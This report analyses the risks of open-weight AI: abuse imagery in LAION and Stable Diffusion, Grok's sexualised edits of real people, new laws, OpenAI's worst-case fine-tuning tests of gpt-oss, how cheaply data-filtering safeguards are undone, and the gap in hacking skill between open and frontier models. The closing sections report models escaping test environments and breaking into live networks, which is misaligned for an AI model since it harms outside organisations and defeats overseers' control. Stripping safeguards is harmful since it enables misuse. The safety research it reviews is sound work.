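Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse imagery, mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known material, so that nobody at Stanford had to view them. He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

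LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, took it down in December 2023. The following August, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, which lets developers train new models without the known illegal images. But the withdrawal did not affect models that had already been trained or copies of the old list that people had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people sharing it, when no central body hosts the data.

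Cleaning the training data also probably would not have prevented much of the misuse. The suspected items made up fewer than one in a million of the links, and offenders were adding abuse imagery themselves by training the model further. Filtering helps most when the removed material is hard to replace, but the people most determined to misuse this model already had collections of such imagery.

Stability AI filtered its data more heavily from version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion onward. DIGIT reports that this made adult content harder to produce. People who wanted such content could keep using an earlier version. Thiel therefore asked websites to stop offering older models that lacked safeguards and were often used for abuse imagery. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making an older version disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

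One older, lightly filtered version, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway ML then removed it, calling this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. The removal made the model harder for newcomers to find, but saved copies remained in use. The IWF found fewer still images the next year, but its analysts say offenders may have moved to video.

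### Closed services and the Grok episode

Defenders of open release can point out that closed services have also produced abusive images in very large numbers. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures can't be compared directly with the IWF's, because the group estimated how many images Grok made and used a broader definition of "sexualised" than the legal test that IWF analysts apply.

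The episode shows that keeping a model closed does little good if the company doesn't use its control. xAI could have blocked these requests from the start. After a public outcry, it limited the feature to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Stability AI could not impose such limits on Stable Diffusion once it had released the model's weights.

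The two cases also involved different kinds of abuse. Grok made it easy for ordinary users to humiliate someone in public, while offenders used open models in private to make more extreme material and to reproduce the same victims repeatedly. Other services fall between these two cases. The IWF has found that members of the public reached companion chatbots through advertisements on mainstream social media, and that these chatbots simulated children and generated criminal images. It also reports that "nudifying" apps now make sexual videos from ordinary photographs. Users of these apps never download a model, but the apps may run open models on their own servers.

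In the first half of 2026, children sent 420 reports of images they believed were faked to a British service that helps them get explicit images of themselves taken down, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### What governments did

AI-generated abuse imagery was already illegal in Britain under laws from 1978 and 2009, but it was still legal to own a model retrained to make it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, made that illegal too. Under sections 72 to 74, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer "a thing" intended for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or an online service.

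The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so it doesn't cover a general image generator that criminals happen to misuse. The government promises in its factsheet that the law "will not criminalise AI developers". A website that hosts an illegal model for a user is safe from prosecution if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out, which gives model-sharing sites a reason to act on complaints. The offence in England and Wales also covers British citizens and companies acting abroad, but not foreign suppliers operating there.

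Parliament did not bring the offence into force immediately. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that only certain provisions of the Act took effect on 29 June. In late August the official text still marked the three sections as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), published in October, described adapting such models as already illegal, which may have been premature.

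Other British measures apply to services and websites. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Act requires chatbots, including Grok, to protect users from illegal content, and bans nudification apps. In October the Home Office issued police guidance on the offences covering these apps, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). In November the regulator Ofcom proposed tougher rules on abuse imagery for online platforms, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Platforms can match uploads against fingerprints of known images, but this works poorly on newly generated images, which are not on any list until someone finds them.

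The European Union has moved more slowly. Some member states still do not criminalise AI-generated abuse imagery, and a proposed update to the EU's directive on child sexual abuse would require them to. Lawmakers were still negotiating the update in March 2026, when the IWF published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), and the IWF was still calling for EU action in October. The IWF also reported that talks on a separate regulation about online child sexual abuse were resuming in Brussels around September.

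In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The law does not restrict the tools used to make them. In September 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) examined what else Congress might do, and noted that both open models and models sold to the general public could produce this material.

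### Whether these laws displaced rules on the race

These laws punish people who make or share the images, ban tools built to make them, and impose duties on platforms. None of them limits how fast companies develop AI. If the attention route were at work, attention to this harm would have led lawmakers to drop or delay broader rules.

Britain comes closest to fitting that description. In July 2024 its government promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 it had taken the abuse-imagery measures through much of Parliament but had not introduced the bill on powerful models. But press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration and a dispute over copyright. The abuse-imagery offences were part of a large policing bill that the Home Office was going to introduce anyway. They may still have taken up some of the time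 ministers had for AI, but they were not the main obstacle.

Elsewhere, the order of events counts against the idea that attention to abuse imagery displaces broader AI regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act, with duties for developers of the most capable models, in 2024, and was still negotiating over abuse imagery two years later. California criminalised AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024 and passed a safety law for frontier developers in 2025, so the narrow law did not prevent the broad one. These few examples can't rule out that attention to abuse imagery kept other broad bills from being written. But the two kinds of law had largely separate targets, and a compute threshold for frontier models would have missed Stable Diffusion, which was trained with far less compute.

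This misuse may be increasing support for broader rules. The IWF wants Britain to make companies evaluate and safeguard their models before release. The 2026 Act only lets ministers authorise organisations to test models without breaking the law, and companies have no duty to take part. In a Savanta survey of 2,204 British adults, which the IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before putting products on the market. People can easily agree with that in a survey, and a testing duty would not by itself slow the AI race. But it would matter most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release.

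## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the test of marginal risk

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It first tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone altered it to cause harm. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. This makes gpt-oss the best-documented case of a company deciding that an open-weight model was safe enough to publish.

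### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger model as close in performance to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 GB.

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making known biological threats. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology as a precaution.

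OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in any area as released, that a skilled attacker could not raise it to High in biology or cybersecurity, and that it would not significantly advance what open models in general could do in biology.

The evidence on altered versions comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Since users can train refusals away, these refusal rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could do. The OpenAI team therefore made and tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b adapted for harm, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They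 did not release the adapted versions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker getting past its safeguards. They also compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose successor Kimi K3 later set off an American debate about bans.

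The table combines the biology results from the two documents.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Adapted gpt-oss against experts | Adapted gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | higher | about equal to all three |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | about equal to Kimi K2 |
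| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | lower | slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% (80th percentile) | lower | above all three |

The adapted model did well on written knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, the task with which a novice would probably need the most help. It scored one point above o3 on practical knowledge but below it on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the adapted model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

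In cybersecurity, the team used "capture the flag" puzzles, which involve breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. On the professional-level puzzles, the adapted model came within three percentage points of o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the adapted model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. A patient attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. No model could break into any of five simulated networks without help, and the two documents differ on whether any succeeded with hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Adapting the model for hacking hardly helped with these weaknesses, but a better general-purpose model might not have them.

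OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold. The company also asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the methods. These reviewers read a draft of the study, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question the study's authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. It declined a request to give the model stronger supporting software in every test because it expected little gain. The reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

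Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training data was small, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful work.

### What marginal risk measures

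OpenAI's third question was about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had argued for judging open models this way. If a model can help with a cyberattack, that does not yet show that releasing it makes cyberattacks more likely, because attackers may get the same help from a closed model or an ordinary web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

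1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk. They also found that some studies seemed to disagree because they covered different steps and relied on different assumptions.

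OpenAI's study covers the threat, the comparison with other models and the uncertainties well, though it is weaker on defences. Wallace and colleagues treat test scores as all that determines how much risk a model adds, but the same score could be more or less dangerous depending on, for example, how well companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

The US government also adopted the idea. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, compares the risks of open models with those of closed models and other existing technologies, partly to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives that are just as risky. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks,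 including how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to act. But NTIA acknowledged that evidence for restricting a capability might appear only after someone had built or released a model that had it.

### How small steps can add up

A model's marginal risk depends on what other developers have already released, so it can change within weeks. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found the adapted gpt-oss generally ahead. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the adapted model. This supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of the release had fallen only because other companies had published stronger models.

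A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps a novice on a scale from 0 to 100, and the help becomes dangerous at 60. The best open model scores 45, and every developer may release a model that scores up to 3 points above the best open one. If developers release a model every two months and each adds the full 3 points, the fifth reaches 60 after ten months. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but together they have added 15 points. The individual steps might also be too small for a test to detect, since some of OpenAI's results had margins of error of several percentage points.

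Developers could avoid this by measuring every release against the same starting point. If they allowed a rise of 6 points above the original 45, the third release, at 54, would fail. They could also set a fixed ceiling, such as 55, that applied whatever their rivals had released. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual climb and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is such a ceiling, so the company did not rely on marginal risk alone.

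However, a ceiling achieves little if other developers ignore it. Once Kimi K2 was public, withholding gpt-oss would have barely hindered an attacker who could use Kimi K2 instead. OpenAI's comparison probably understates this, because the team adapted gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models. Commey's model of withholding leads to the same conclusion.

This argument is good when the other model is a substitute. But two models with the same score may differ in how easily people can run or adapt them, and gpt-oss-20b needs little enough memory to run on many home computers. The argument also implies that release has smaller benefits. If gpt-oss offers little to an attacker because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 are already available, it also offers less to a hospital or university. Every developer in the made-up example could have used the same argument, including the one whose model reached 60.

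Marginal risk is therefore a poor basis for a rule meant to slow a race. The rule would loosen each time a developer it didn't cover published a stronger model, so the least cautious developer would in effect set the standard for the others. A rule based on an absolute measure, such as a compute threshold, would not loosen this way, but the developers it covered would still face competition from the rest.

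### What Chinese developers reported

The Chinese models that OpenAI used for comparison came with much less information about safety. Casper and colleagues examined what developers had written about ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. They looked for five kinds of safeguard: removing unsafe training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing altered versions, releasing in stages, and tracing copies. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences about removing unsafe training data and nothing on the other four. DeepSeek's report on R1 and Z.AI's on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five. The survey, which used download figures from October 2025, did not include Moonshot AI.

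Most other companies reported little more. Google wrote one to three sentences about training data for Gemma 3, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote a paragraph each, and IBM wrote a section. Only OpenAI reported tests of altered versions, and none of the ten developers mentioned tamper resistance, staged release or tracing. Casper and colleagues caution that a company may have used safeguards without mentioning them. The survey did not cover Qwen3Guard, a separate model Alibaba released to screen for harmful content. Qwen3Guard can help honest developers who build on Qwen3, but an attacker can leave it out.

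By 2026 at least one Chinese developer had published much more. Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. The framework says that Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages because of the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework is a clear change from the GLM-4.5 report of a year earlier, though it is the company's own account, and a careful procedure doesn't prove that the model was safe.

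### What developers can build in before release

Filtering the training data is the leading candidate for a safeguard that attackers can't easily remove, but it doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have had no substantial effect.

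*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a more thorough filter. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered text. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

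To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but performed normally on unrelated subjects.

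The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. The models in the study were small and weak by the standards of their time, so the results may not hold for leading models.

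Later work has made filtering look less durable. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a skilled attacker who already has suitable text could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that getting the text would be the real obstacle, since the research datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to create.

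In some fields, the data is easier to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences, which biologists use in research and developers usually release openly. They trained models of five sizes on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger ones, but left them about as good at other tasks. Further training on the missing proteins, which came from a public database, restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model.

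Image models can produce unsafe images even after their training data has been filtered. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model still did so 16.6% of the time after its developers removed every training image their filter judged unsafe. When they trained it further on only safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%, possibly because the model had become more capable and realistic. Filters also remove too much in some cases and too little in others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents discards good material. It also notes that an early language model could manage basic French although its training data seemed to contain none.

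Developers may be able to do better by suppressing the knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this on medical knowledge in a model with one billion parameters. Bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the $100 estimate, the attack would cost more than $2,000. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and subjects, but it suggests that a small group may still be able to afford the computing even after a large improvement.

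Such safeguards can still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download.

### Tiered release and the cost of caution

Researchers do not yet know whether they can make open-weight models resistant enough to stop determined attackers. Casper and colleagues list this among 16 open technical problems and add that companies have little incentive to work on them. The 2026 framework therefore concentrates on the decision to release. It recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, and tests of what a well-resourced attacker could make of the weights. It then sorts models into three zones:

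- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer releases the model in stages or limits access to approved users.
- Red: the model crosses a fixed limit in an area such as biological threats, and the developer suspends the release.

The red limits are absolute, so a series of small steps would eventually reach them. But the framework also recommends lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier, which brings back the problem of the moving baseline. As the frontier advances, a model could be well below it and still be more capable than one that needed full testing a year earlier. The framework partly addresses this by recommending that developers periodically review whether gradual progress has changed what is safe to release.

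*Beyond the Binary* places a heavier burden on developers, proposing that they release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. It also notes that, without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Critics of such caution say it would keep open models permanently behind the frontier. Open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, and a long safety review would widen the gap. People who depend on open models, including independent researchers and defenders who need to run AI on their own systems, would always have to use weaker ones, and a few companies would keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Supporters of caution accept part of this. Casper and colleagues say that keeping some models closed could seriously hinder open science or concentrate power, and the 2026 framework says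 that open models can strengthen society's defences.

A developer might argue that an open model is safe to release by showing that it is too weak to be dangerous, that attackers can't remove its safeguards, or that society can cope with the misuse. OpenAI relied mainly on weakness for gpt-oss, and that argument will fail once open models are capable enough. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. No one has yet built safeguards that attackers can't remove, and stronger defences against biological threats could take years to build. A rule that required proof of safety could therefore become an indefinite ban on the most capable open models, even if regulators intended only a delay.

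A developer could give defenders the model for a fixed period before releasing it to everyone else, which would avoid an indefinite ban. This delay would help more with software flaws, which defenders can sometimes repair within weeks, than with biological threats. Rivals could also publish first and win over users during the delay, so companies would find it hard to keep to it voluntarily.

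## Cyberattacks with open-weight models and the gap to the frontier

Defenders already have something of a head start, because the best closed models are better at hacking than any open-weight model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated this gap at four to seven months, based on two open-weight models and two kinds of test. Most other measurements of the gap fall between three and seven months.

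### How UK AISI measured the lag

To measure how far an open-weight model is behind the frontier, UK AISI finds a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at the time.

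The first test had 70 short tasks, each on one skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight normally require someone with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

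The second test used "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest closed models at hacking.

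The "four to seven months" range covers two different results: GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks. V4-Pro was even further behind on the long attacks. UK AISI trusts the long-attack result less because it has only a few ranges. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may just be bad at following a long plan, and the results don't show which. The institute also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network.

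The estimate is also backward-looking, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

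The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder gives the average for the leading American models as 76%. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The length of the lag therefore depends on the milestone. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3, an open model, completed it once about three months later but could not yet do so reliably, and it had not caught up at all on full control in ExploitBench.

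UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the open-weight Kimi model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights in November, and the institute concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Closed models had also improved. A week earlier, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

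### Why the measurements disagree

Several groups have measured the lag in other ways. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of that index for hacking skills. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, estimated how long a human would take to do the tasks that models can manage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match closed models' scores.

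| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on harder simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | open models on 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
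| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Open models seem to trail the frontier by somewhat more in hacking than in general ability, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, 151.6 points for general ability. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, a range that extends above the 158.2 points of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is also unusually uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

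How a model compares with the frontier also depends on the skill tested. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, showed a similar pattern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security problems and finding flaws. Open models have come closest to the frontier in work that defenders also do, and have been slower to catch up in building attacks.

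Distillation may be one reason for the gap. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.AI had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models, and The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak attack scores. A model trained on a closed model's answers presumably learns the skills those answers show, but safeguards keep the closed model from writing attacks for most customers.

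A lag in months also corresponds to a difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in ability.

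Price also complicates the comparison. UK AISI gave all models the same limit on how much text they could process, but a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs don't help if the model never gets past a certain step, but they could make up for part of the lag if it succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did.

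### What attackers have done with open models

Criminals and states certainly use AI in cyberattacks, but it is much harder to show that a particular attack used an open-weight model. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a May 2026 report by Google about criminals who were preparing a mass attack. Google assessed with high confidence that AI had helped them develop a working exploit for a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker had not yet had a chance to fix. This is good evidence that criminals use AI for serious hacking, but it doesn't establish that they used an open model. The commentary urges the UK to clarify investigators' powers "before criminal use becomes routine", which implies that it isn't routine yet.

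Sanabria's newsletter *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) described attackers using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He had seen little sign that AI-made zero-days were becoming normal. Criminals still make plenty of money from old, unpatched flaws, so they have no reason to look for new ones. A model well behind the frontier is good enough for phishing, so a lag of a few months between open-weight and frontier models doesn't protect anyone from it.

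Advertisements for chatbots without safeguards are weaker evidence, because they show that there is a market but not how well a product works, what harm its buyers have done or even whether the model inside is open. Sellers on criminal forums have offered such chatbots since at least 2023, when one promoted WormGPT as built on the open model GPT-J. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that one ran on the open model Mixtral and the other on Grok, which was closed.

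The clearest laboratory demonstration of what an attacker could do exploits the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. They succeeded for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A criminal would still have to lure victims to the attack and profit from it without being caught.

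In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) proposed a test of whether such abilities lead to disaster. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it, and Anthropic warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.AI published the weights. He thought an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

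A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In the same month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert still largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. Neither event settles the question, because a wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, and cryptocurrency firms lost money to hackers long before anyone had these models.

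His test may also have started too early. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. UK AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new cyber ranges, and that model's weights have been public only since November.

The lack of known cases may also reflect a lack of monitoring. Anthropic was able to report that a group of spies used Claude in 2025, but no company monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer. Small attacks with open models could therefore go unrecognised for years. People would notice a collapse of hospitals or payment systems, whichever model caused it, and so far the worst predictions have not come true.

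### Incidents involving closed models

The most serious documented incidents appear to involve closed models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, describes the 2025 spying campaign as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. It also covers the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. A model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into an outside organisation's live network. OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own agents that month, and this appears to be one of them.

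Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

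Banning open weights would have prevented none of the test incidents, and stricter containment at the companies might have prevented all of them. But closed models reach each level of ability first, so the first serious incidents at that level will usually involve them. An open model will have similar ability some months later, and incidents involving it might be harder to stop. OpenAI or Anthropic can shut down its own model once it notices that the model has broken into a company, but a criminal running a downloaded model would not want to shut it down.

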